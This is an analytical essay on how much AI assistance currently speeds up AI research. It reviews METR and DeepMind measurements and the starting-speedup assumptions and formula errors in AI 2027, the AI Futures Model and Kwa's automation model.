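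METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the main rival explanation from April, hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If we apply that share to the whole gain of 0.9, AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, this corresponds to a serial labor speedup of about 3.8x.

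Those figures could easily be too high. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Attributing 80% of that smaller gain to AI gives an overall speedup of 1.32x and a serial labor speedup of about 2x. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9x estimate is too high.

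The tasks in the index are also easy to check, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

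The measured pace also provides a check on staff estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. If that were a serial labor speedup, 12x would make overall progress nearly three times as fast. That is at the top of METR's range, which still includes acceleration from other causes. Some of the effect may not have appeared in finished models yet, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence anyway.

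### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported a very different result in October 2026, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that accompanied its new flagship model. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, DeepMind found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from start to finish, based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists.

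AI was writing more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. DeepMind handed 11.9% of changes over entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what had gone wrong in training runs. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal DeepMind test.

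DeepMind also tracks its models on an index of 92 tests. Since April 1 the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data are consistent both with no speedup and with AI having started to help quite a lot. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and investment.

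Others at Google were more enthusiastic. In the same week, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to build their successors. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's contribution to its own improvement was driving the recent leap in capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) says he credited AI with only part of the gains, and notes that the interview gave no figure.

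An unspecified part of the gains is compatible with the October report, and Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after several newer models had come out. But Gemini 4 is a poor test of how much AI helped. Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* quotes DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick calling the model's pretraining run the company's largest and most ambitious, so compute and AI assistance increased together.

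The same article gives an example of how a large AI improvement to one part of training can have only a small effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering algorithms, found a 23% speedup for a calculation routine used to train Gemini, which reduced Gemini's training time by about 1%.

### How visible a 1.2x speedup would be

For early 2026, cautious estimates put the overall progress speedup near 1.2x. Todd uses that figure, and *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, gives about 1.15x for a 1.6x speedup in engineering. A speedup of this size would be very hard to see in any of these series:

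| Measure | Effect of a 1.2x speedup after one year | Size of ordinary variation or error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | About 3 extra points | Mythos Preview was about 5 points above the old trend |
| METR's time horizon | A horizon about 1.5 times as long | The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate |
| DeepMind's index | Growth of 0.109 points a month instead of 0.091 | Growth of 0.118 was not significant after about half a year |

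The time-horizon row assumes that AI assistance shortens the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6. At that rate, the difference would take a little over two years to exceed the error on a single model like Opus 4.5. Combining many models reduces random error, but not errors they share. For example, METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

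METR estimates Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9x, with an interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. With the same relative precision, a year in which the true speedup was 1.2x would produce an interval from about 0.95x to 1.8x, which includes 1x, meaning no speedup. These intervals cover only statistical error. A new training method or one unusually large model can also change the pace by far more than 20%.

A steady trend is therefore weak evidence against a starting value of 1.2x. It is stronger evidence against 2x, which would double the pace while it lasted, unless another source of progress fell sharply at about the same time.

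### Figures that companies could report

Separating AI's effect from other influences on the pace of progress requires information that companies mostly keep private. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen metrics that would help. They consider benchmarks insufficient because most test software engineering, while research also involves choosing which ideas to pursue. They also note that a high score may not lead to faster work in a real company.

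Several of their metrics would replace guesses in forecasters' existing calculations. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether coding took up half of it, as Kwa assumed. Data on the number of researchers and how compute was divided among uses would show how fast the inputs were growing before and after AI began to help. Data on capital's share of research spending, the part spent on things like chips rather than staff, would improve on the single year of OpenAI budgets behind one estimate of the labor exponent.

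Chan and colleagues think companies could track headcount, compute and spending fairly easily, but time records would take more work. They suggest that governments collect commercially sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outsiders could estimate headcount and compute from public sources. They also recommend measuring safety research separately, since AI may speed it up less than capabilities research.

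In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for slower AI development, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Claude wasn't yet working fully autonomously on any of the research tasks Anthropic examined. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any moment on Anthropic's most widely used internal platform, and about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety in one week of July.

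These figures are more useful for judging oversight than for setting the starting speedup. Thirty thousand agents could be running essential experiments or doing a huge number of nonessential tasks. Data on how companies divide compute between experiments and final training runs would be more helpful, because Whitfill and Wu had to apply one reported ratio to every company and year. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor its measurements.

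OpenAI and Anthropic have since published another kind of data, their pretraining loss over time. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it leaves out what the model later learns from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers this a drawback for a measure that companies might use to limit AI progress, because models learn much of their skill at coding and science in that later stage. The omission is partly an advantage for detecting a research speedup, because if loss also began to fall faster, larger reinforcement learning runs couldn't be the reason. Outsiders would still need to know how much compute went into each pretraining run to tell better research from bigger models.

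## AI 2027: a starting multiplier set by judgment

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, when forecasters had very little evidence for a starting speedup. METR's first trial was still running, and Anthropic's staff surveys were months away. The scenario's timelines model needed a value for the speedup in software progress, which AI 2027 calls a multiplier, so its forecasters used their own judgment.

### Where 3% to 30% came from

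*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The model's middle value was the geometric mean of those two figures, about 9.5%, which the forecasters usually round to a multiplier of 1.1x.

Jurkovic also guessed the speedup from AI that could "saturate" RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, by scoring about as well as the best human could with eight hours for each task. Jurkovic expected this AI to be roughly twice as useful as the AI of 2024 and to make algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster. The geometric mean of 5% and 60% is about 17%, which gives a multiplier of 1.17x. Lifland roughly agreed with both guesses.

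Lifland and Jurkovic gave a short argument for these numbers. They pictured an agent that still needed a lot of supervision on real eight-hour tasks but could sometimes work for hours with little help. They thought it might make many researchers 50% more productive, and that compute bottlenecks might reduce this to a 15% gain in algorithmic progress. This is a steeper discount than in Greenblatt's conversion, which would turn a 1.5x serial labor speedup into 1.25x for software. Getting down to 1.15x takes a labor exponent of about 0.34, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. Nobody had measured the 50%, and the forecasters gave no separate argument for the 3% to 30%.

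Kokotajlo and Lifland say they based their multipliers on reasoning about the research process and on surveys of AI researchers. They rely most on surveys that asked about hypothetical scenarios, and they used these mainly for the multiplier of an AI more capable than a superhuman coder. Such surveys are poor evidence about the coding assistants of 2024. In December 2025 the forecasters added a disclaimer to the timelines forecast, saying that it depends substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

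The guess was plausible. The model assumed that software and compute each supplied half of AI progress in 2024, so a software multiplier of 1.1x meant an overall progress speedup of only 1.05x. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later gave about the same figure, 5%, for the summer of 2025. However, the range of 3% to 30% excluded the possibility that AI had no effect or slowed research down, and METR's first trial soon found a slowdown.

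### From a multiplier to a date

The timelines model has two versions. The simpler one starts from the early 2025 time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and extends the trend to the level a superhuman coder would need. The more detailed one starts from the point when AI saturates RE-Bench and adds estimates for the abilities that would still be missing, such as handling huge codebases and working without test results to learn from.

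Both versions first estimate how much progress is needed, measured in months at the 2024 pace. The simulation then moves forward one day at a time. Each day, compute adds half a day's worth of 2024 progress, and software adds half a day's worth times the multiplier. On the first day, with a multiplier of 1.1x, AI advances by 1.05 days' worth of 2024 progress. The multiplier then climbs toward the value the forecasters chose for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median for that value was 5.5x and Lifland's was 8.5x.

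The path between the two values matters a great deal, because most of the forecast takes place there. Lifland's intuition was that going from a speedup of X% to one of 2X% is about equally hard for any X. The gain, meaning the multiplier minus 1, should therefore grow by a constant factor for each month of 2024 progress. If f is the fraction of the required progress that is complete, a path from 1.1x to 8.5x follows this formula:

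multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^f

The published code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, so the multiplier itself grew by a constant factor:

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^f

Halfway to a superhuman coder, the intended formula gives 1.87x (1 + 0.1 × 75^0.5), while the formula in the code gives 3.06x (1.1 × 7.73^0.5).

| Share of required progress completed | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
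|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 25% | 1.29x | 1.83x |
| 50% | 1.87x | 3.06x |
| 75% | 3.55x | 5.10x |
| 100% | 8.50x | 8.50x |

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifts the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. A simplified case gives a similar answer. Suppose a superhuman coder is 60 months away at the 2024 rate of progress, roughly the median in the simpler version, and compute keeps growing at its 2024 rate. The coder would then arrive in 39 calendar months under the intended formula and 31 under the formula in the code.

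The error also made the starting value look unimportant. The next table repeats the calculation for both ends of Jurkovic's range:

| Starting multiplier | Calendar months, intended formula | Calendar months, formula in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03x | 43 | 32 |
| 1.1x | 39 | 31 |
| 1.3x | 34 | 29 |

A tenfold difference in the starting gain moved the date by about three months with the error, but moves it by almost ten months with the intended formula. This is because the intended formula depends on how many times the gain has to double. A gain of 3% needs about eight doublings to reach 750%, while a gain of 30% needs fewer than five. The formula in the code treated 1.03x and 1.3x as nearly the same starting point, so anyone who tested the published model's sensitivity to the starting value would have wrongly concluded that it hardly mattered.

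### What the formula implied about the past

A computational physicist who writes as titotal exposed the problem in a long critique in June 2025. Titotal pointed out that nothing about the formula was specific to 2025, so it should also give sensible values for earlier years. With Jurkovic's median settings, however, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress at most about 30% faster, which is about 15% for AI progress as a whole.

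The formula also gives multipliers below 1x for past dates, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. With Lifland's median values and 60 months of required progress, the multiplier stays below 1x until less than three months before the forecast begins. titotal calculated that, to give no speedup in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025, the formula would need a multiplier of only 1.17x at the superhuman coder milestone, which would leave almost no feedback loop.

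titotal did not suspect a coding error and concluded that the formula itself was bad. The critique also objected to the label "exponential" for some of the simulated futures. In those runs the time horizon doubled at a steady rate per month of 2024 progress, but the multiplier then squeezed more and more of those months into each calendar month, so growth over time was faster than exponential. A reader could easily have taken the "exponential" runs for a simple continuation of METR's trend.

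These speedups had a large effect on the forecast, though the forecasters had barely explained the formula behind them. When titotal switched the speedups off in the more detailed version, Lifland's median date became about four years later. Another reader who ran the code got a smaller change, from the end of 2028 to March 2031.

Lifland responded within days, and more fully late in the year, accepting the complaint about the past and tracing it to the missing subtraction. The original code gives some evidence that this was a slip. It stored each multiplier as its gain, with the 1 already subtracted, which would be an odd choice for someone who meant to interpolate the whole multiplier. The corrected formula can't fall below 1x, however far back it is run. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

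To test the corrected formula, Lifland collected six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had sped up research before checking how well the curve matched them. The combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on METR's measure when the forecast came out, was 1.09x. The curve matched the estimates for the earlier models reasonably well. But the six people were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the project, and they were guessing about the past much as Jurkovic had guessed about the present. The test therefore shows that the corrected formula agrees with the group's beliefs, but can't show whether those beliefs are right.

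In the fuller response, the group also admitted a smaller mistake in the starting value. The 1.1x multiplier compared research in 2025 with research that used no AI, but the simulation applied it to the pace of 2024, which already included some help from AI. The group estimated that this help had sped up research by 1.03x to 1.08x, so the simulation should have started at about 1.02x to 1.07x. The AI Futures Project later found the same kind of double counting in its newer model.

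The two sides still disagree about whether such a model is worth having. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual reasons behind it or a good fit to past data, and that adding parameters makes the problem worse when METR's trend had only 11 data points. Lifland and colleagues answer that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. titotal's criticism seems right for the starting value, which was a guess that the model did not further support. But titotal could find the contradiction only because the forecasters had written their guesses as a formula and published the code.

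### Newman's bottleneck objection

Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, made a different criticism in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The multipliers in AI 2027 start between 1.03x and 1.3x, reach 5x for a superhuman coder and eventually rise to 2,000x. Newman argued that speedups on that scale require AI to accelerate nearly every part of research, including collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. By Amdahl's law, if AI didn't speed up even 1% of the work, the overall speedup could not exceed 100x.

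Newman also doubted Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that better-chosen experiments would make up for slow work elsewhere. Good judgment about experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire well after it can write the code for them.

In the discussion below the post, Newman agreed that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the later milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is better than the best human at the whole job, so no essential research task is left for slower people to do. Any remaining limit must come from something else, such as compute. The objection is stronger for the years before that milestone, when AI can do much of the coding but people still do most of the rest. The starting value matters in those years, which are also when the faulty formula gave too much speedup.

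### A speedup that never wore off

The forecasters later identified a second flaw, which a correct starting value and formula would not have fixed. In the original model, if AI doubled the speed of research and never improved further, software would improve twice as fast forever. This ignores the diminishing returns that come as good ideas get harder to find.

An update in May 2025 changed this by assuming that each doubling of the total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress. For example, suppose a company has put in one unit of effort so far, and without AI it would add one unit next year, two the year after and four the year after that. Its total would go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is three doublings in three years. Now suppose AI doubles the effort in each of those years. The company adds 2, 4 and 8 units, and its total goes from 1 to 3, 7 and 15. That is 3.9 doublings,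 whereas the original model would have counted six.

In this example, the company with AI starts out much faster, but its lead over the company without AI never exceeds one doubling, or one year's progress. A constant speedup gives it a head start but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. To keep growing faster, the company needs AI whose help keeps increasing. A forecaster who accepts this has to care at least as much about how quickly uplift is growing as about its starting level.

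This change had the largest effect of any in the May update. It moved Lifland's median 13 months later in the simpler version and eight months later in the more detailed one. In the simpler version, the whole update moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and correcting the interpolation then moved it to November 2029. Two errors in the treatment of AI's help therefore accounted for most of the 27-month delay. Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which the forecasters rightly describe as a substantial change that still left 2027 possible.

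In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with its *AI Futures Model*, which put the median date for a superhuman coder about five years later than the simpler version had. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would have less effect on research before that milestone, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because of lower speedups along the way. The coding error explains only half of the reduction in those speedups. The rest reflects the Project's view that even its intended path from 1.1x to 8.5x had been too optimistic.

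### A lower estimate for early 2025

The starting value also came down. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For uplift, the figure was 17%, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the beginning of the scenario.

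In a comment under the post, the AI Futures Project said it had published AI 2027 before METR's slowdown result came out, and that its starting estimate would otherwise have been lower. It still believed that uplift had grown a lot during 2025, and thought the 17% was arguably too harsh a grade. Kokotajlo has said that uplift rose about as steeply as expected, but from a lower level. On those numbers, AI's help with research was about eight months behind the scenario. But both the slope and the level are estimates by the same small group, so they are weak evidence that the group had the slope right.

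The scenario's next checkpoint was a software multiplier of 1.9x by the end of 2026, which looked far off in February. The latest evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff with a median of 2x. The AI Futures Project interpreted this as coding uplift and expected it to be much smaller after accounting for compute bottlenecks. A multiplier of 1.9x requires a serial labor speedup of about 3.2x under Greenblatt's conversion.

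By the autumn it looked much closer. METR's October study of Anthropic implies overall speedups of 1.32x to 1.7x. If software supplies two thirds of progress, those correspond to a software multiplier of about 1.5x to 2x. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again later in 2026, it judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted.

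## Models that place today's AI on an automation curve

AI 2027's forecasters guessed one speedup for the present and another for a superhuman coder, then interpolated between them. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead calculates the speedup from the share of coding tasks that AI can do. That share rises along a curve as AI becomes more capable, and the forecaster's starting value determines where today's AI is on the curve. In February 2026, Kwa built a much smaller model based on the same idea.

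### How the AI Futures Model draws its curve

The AI Futures Project divides its forecast into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI comes to match the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI improves itself without needing people. Today's uplift matters mainly in the first stage.

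The curve for coding is logistic, or S-shaped. The share of tasks AI can do rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in it moves AI the same distance to the right.

An ordinary logistic curve gets ever closer to 100% without reaching it, so people would always have some coding left to do. The project thinks this is unrealistic and lets the curve level off at 105%. The curve then crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute, where the model places the Automated Coder. (Kwa finds the figure of 105% somewhat arbitrary.)

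The December version finds that level using METR's time horizons. It first simulates how fast effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, which turns METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. It then extends the trend until the time horizon is as long as the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. Lifland's median requirement was about 125 years of skilled human work. The level found this way gives one point on the curve, and today's coding uplift gives another. With the 105% ceiling, these two points determine the whole curve.

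The AI Futures Model then converts the share of tasks AI can do into an amount of labor. It divides human engineers and AI copies optimally among the tasks and combines the results with a CES function. Its ρ is −2, which means that extra work on one task makes up only slightly for too little on another. Suppose AI could do half of all coding tasks instantly and for free. The engineers would move to the other half and do twice as much of it. The uplift would be 2x if the tasks were perfect complements, and it is 2.83x with a ρ of −2. The model's actual uplift is lower because AI is at first only somewhat faster than people at the tasks it can do.

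Since the time horizon already determines how capable an Automated Coder must be, the starting value affects only how much AI helps on the way there. In a simplified calculation with perfect complements and free AI labor, if AI assistance is now equivalent to having 1.8 times as many engineers, it will be equivalent to having about 6 times as many when AI is halfway to the Automated Coder in log effective compute. If the starting value is 1.2 times, the value at the halfway point will be only 3.3 times.

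### A starting value of 1.6x, then 1.8x

The model's website at first gave the median estimate of today's coding uplift as 1.6x, but the correct value was 1.8x. When Kwa used the 1.6x figure in a discussion, Lifland didn't recognize it, and then found that the website hadn't been updated after a last-minute change to the parameter. The uplift is a parallel labor speedup, so having the AI is like having 1.8 times as many software engineers, plus the staff needed to coordinate them.

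The AI Futures Project gave little evidence for either number. It said that data support only some of the model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It cited two sources on present-day uplift: an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed productivity gains above 100%, and METR's finding that people overestimate such gains. It concluded that the true effect was unclear but probably above zero. 1.8x is a reasonable compromise between the two sources, but neither measured how many extra engineers Anthropic's AI was worth.

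The model takes the square root of 1.8x to get a serial speedup of 1.34x. After accounting for limited compute, it gave a software progress speedup of only 1.1x with Lifland's median parameters. AI 2027 started with the same multiplier, but the new model applied it to the better AI of late 2025. A forecaster who mistook the 1.8x for a software progress speedup would start the feedback loop with a gain of 80% instead of 10%.

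### Why the superhuman coder moved by five years

With every parameter at Lifland's median, the simpler AI 2027 model produced a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, run the same way, produced one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the difference to four changes:

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
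| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labor | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Smaller speedups were therefore the largest single cause, and only part of the reduction came from fixing AI 2027's interpolation error.

The new curve gives a smaller speedup at the halfway point than AI 2027 did. The faulty AI 2027 code made software progress 3.06 times as fast there, and the intended formula would have made it 1.87 times as fast. In the simplified version of the new curve, AI at the halfway point is equivalent to having about 6 times as many engineers, or to staff working 2.4 times as fast. With labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.55, that makes software progress 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Large gains in coding still arrive before the Automated Coder, but limits on coordination and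 compute remove most of their effect on research.

The delay also depends on the version of the old model. The version that gave January 2027 assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. Without that assumption, the old model gave September 2028, and the delay was three and a quarter years.

Several newspapers presented the new model as a retreat by forecasters who had been sure of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that these articles compared different kinds of estimates. AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year. The articles compared that year with the date the new model produces when each parameter is set to its median, which can differ a lot from the median of many simulations. They also treated Lifland's parameters, which were the website's default at the time,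 as Kokotajlo's view.

The forecasters' own expectations moved less than the model did. In April 2025, Lifland forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the model did, to allow for mistakes in the model. In December, Lifland's median for the somewhat weaker Automated Coder was mid-2032. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The model's two-year change alone therefore doesn't show how far the lower speedups changed the forecasters' minds.

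### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa's model for METR (2026) applies one automation curve to all AI research, including coding and the choice of experiments. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took about 15 hours to build and write up.

Kwa assumes that AI is so fast at the tasks it can do that they never hold anyone up. People then work only on the rest. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, the same staff can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labor into each remaining task:

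speedup = 1/(1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, and the result is a parallel labor speedup. Kwa guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, for a starting value between 1.33x and 2x. The model then needs two equations, one for how fast software improves and one for how f changes as it does:

growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers and C the amount of compute, so C × S is the effective compute of the best AI. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set how much extra labor and compute add to research. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69.

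The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets more efficient. Each time software efficiency doubles, researchers need 2^β times as much research output to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. That is 23% more at a β of 0.3 and twice as much at a β of 1.

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. Kwa sets it indirectly, through the guess about f in January 2026. If AI can already do nearly half the tasks, the halfway point must be close. Nothing else fixes the curve's position in Kwa's model, so a higher starting value moves every later milestone closer. In the December AI Futures Model, by contrast, the time horizon fixes the far end of the curve.

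The last parameter, v, is the speed of automation. To get from 50% to 73% of tasks automated, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v runs from 1.5 to 4.2, so this step could take anywhere from 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Kwa's colleague David Rein would raise the bottom of the range for 1/v to 2.1.

A little algebra turns the second equation into a statement about uplift:

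speedup − 1 = (C × S / E)^v

So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the gain from AI doubles at regular intervals. AI 2027's forecasters meant to assume the same about their multiplier but left out the subtraction. Kwa justifies the curve by starting from the point where AI does most of the research. From there, it seems natural that each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what is left, so going from 90% to 99% automation takes about as much progress as going from 99% to 99.9%.

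Kwa describes the starting range as an educated guess based on other forecasting models and on asking around, so the model's rough agreement with the AI Futures Project about today's uplift is not independent evidence. The two models start with about the same speedup in software progress. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, a parallel speedup of 1.6x makes software improve about 1.1 times as fast. Kwa's f covers all research tasks, whereas the AI Futures Project's 1.8x covers only coding. A forecaster who puts 1.8x into Kwa's formula therefore starts too high if AI helps less with the rest of the work.

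### What moves the 2032 date

METR's central result is that AI will be able to do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. Most simulations reach that point in the early to mid 2030s. In most of them, by 2035, software is also between a thousand and ten million times as efficient as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

Much of that output comes from compute. Automating 99% of tasks multiplies the labor on each remaining task by 100, but with an α of 0.21 this raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Kwa assumes that a company's compute will grow 2.6-fold each year until 2029 and more slowly after that, and that its research staff will double each year until 2029. In this model, AI could become transformative even with a fairly weak feedback loop.

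Kwa tested each parameter by holding it at different values while drawing the others at random. Diminishing returns (β) and the speed of automation (v) moved the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. A simplified calculation shows why the starting value is in the second group. Suppose effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, which is Kwa's fivefold growth in software efficiency times 2.6-fold growth in compute. With f at 0.375 and 1/v at 2.85, the middle of both ranges, the gain from AI doubles about every nine months and AI reaches 99% automation in 5.7 years. Changing one value at a time gives:

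| Value changed | One end of Kwa's range | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can already do | 0.25 (1.33x): 6.3 years | 0.5 (2x): 5.1 years |
| Speed of automation, as 1/v | 1.5: 3.0 years | 4.2: 8.4 years |

Varying the starting value across its whole range changes the forecast date by a little over a year, while varying the speed of automation across its range changes it by more than five years. At 99% automation the gain is 99, or 9,900%, which is six to eight doublings from any plausible starting point. An error of one or two doublings in the starting point therefore matters less than an error in how long each doubling takes.

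Diminishing returns matter because effective compute can grow that fast only if software keeps improving. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, growth in staff and compute raises research output about 2.2-fold a year before any further help from AI. If β is 0.3, research output needs to grow only 1.6-fold a year to keep software efficiency growing fivefold a year, so progress speeds up. If β is 1, research output needs to grow fivefold a year, and progress slows sharply.

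The labor share, α/(α + ζ), has surprisingly little effect. Automation is adding labor quickly and companies are adding compute quickly, so research output grows fast whichever counts for more.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless AI progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That seems too strong, because in Kwa's own analysis the median date reaches 2036 once 1/v exceeds 3.6, which is well within the range both Kwa and Rein consider possible. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that a view taking everything into account should be less certain.

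Some of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. The automation curve never reaches 100%, and extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. By contrast, the Cobb-Douglas function for labor and compute makes the predicted dates slightly earlier.

Research taste may be the most consequential omission. Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding and leaves out superhuman taste. The AI Futures Model includes taste, but its AI at first replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, which adds little. *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at choosing and running experiments, and gave the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, a multiplier of 2.30 over the experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Putting these results into the AI Futures Model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.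 The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, so the results may overstate AI's ability. But if AI already chooses experiments this well in real research, a starting speedup based only on coding is too low.

### Uplift against time horizons

Kwa built the simpler model partly out of distrust of time horizons. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The meaning of a time horizon of several years is also unclear. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might need less feedback. Kwa thought even rough estimates of uplift would give much narrower forecasts, because uplift is closer to what forecasters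 want to know.

A reader of the December post raised a related problem. The project expects time horizons to grow faster and faster, partly because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. The reader pointed out that this argument is about how the measure behaves as AI gets more capable and is no reason to expect more capable AI sooner, yet it makes the Automated Coder arrive earlier in the model. Lifland answered that a very long time horizon would be direct evidence that an AI was an Automated Coder. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle how long the horizon must be. Kwa thought 125 years was far more than AI would need for coding to stop being the bottleneck.

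Lifland liked the idea of models based on uplift but doubted they would give much tighter forecasts. Kwa replied with a simple test against the past. Kwa assumed an uplift of 1.6x at the start of 2026, which means AI could do 37.5% of tasks, and assumed that AI could do at most 20% a year earlier, for an uplift of 1.25x. The gain (uplift minus 1) then grew from 0.25 to 0.6, or 2.4-fold, in one year. At that pace, AI would reach 95% automation in about four years. The time-horizon trend would by then reach 14 years, far short of Lifland's 125 years. Kwa concluded that forecasters should already give less weight to dates as late as 2049.

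The argument is clever, but it needs two uplift values, and small changes to either alter the answer a great deal:

| Uplift at the start of 2025 | Uplift at the start of 2026 | Growth of the gain in a year | Years from 2026 to 95% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 1.6x | 2.4-fold | 3.9 |
| 1.25x | 1.8x | 3.2-fold | 2.7 |
| 1.1x | 1.2x | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 1.05x | 1.6x | 12-fold | 1.4 |

Correcting the website's 1.6x to 1.8x takes more than a year off the forecast. If AI was slowing people down in early 2025, as it did in METR's first trial, the calculation fails because it would require AI to do a negative share of tasks.

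Lifland objected that forecasters had very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, including whether the logistic curve is a reasonable description. Kwa accepted much of this. Early measurements of uplift are very useful for predicting later automation if the curve holds, but of little use if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first. A more complicated formula can't help in that case, because nobody can measure its inputs any better than uplift itself. Both agreed that better data were necessary and that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for a forecast by the end of 2026.

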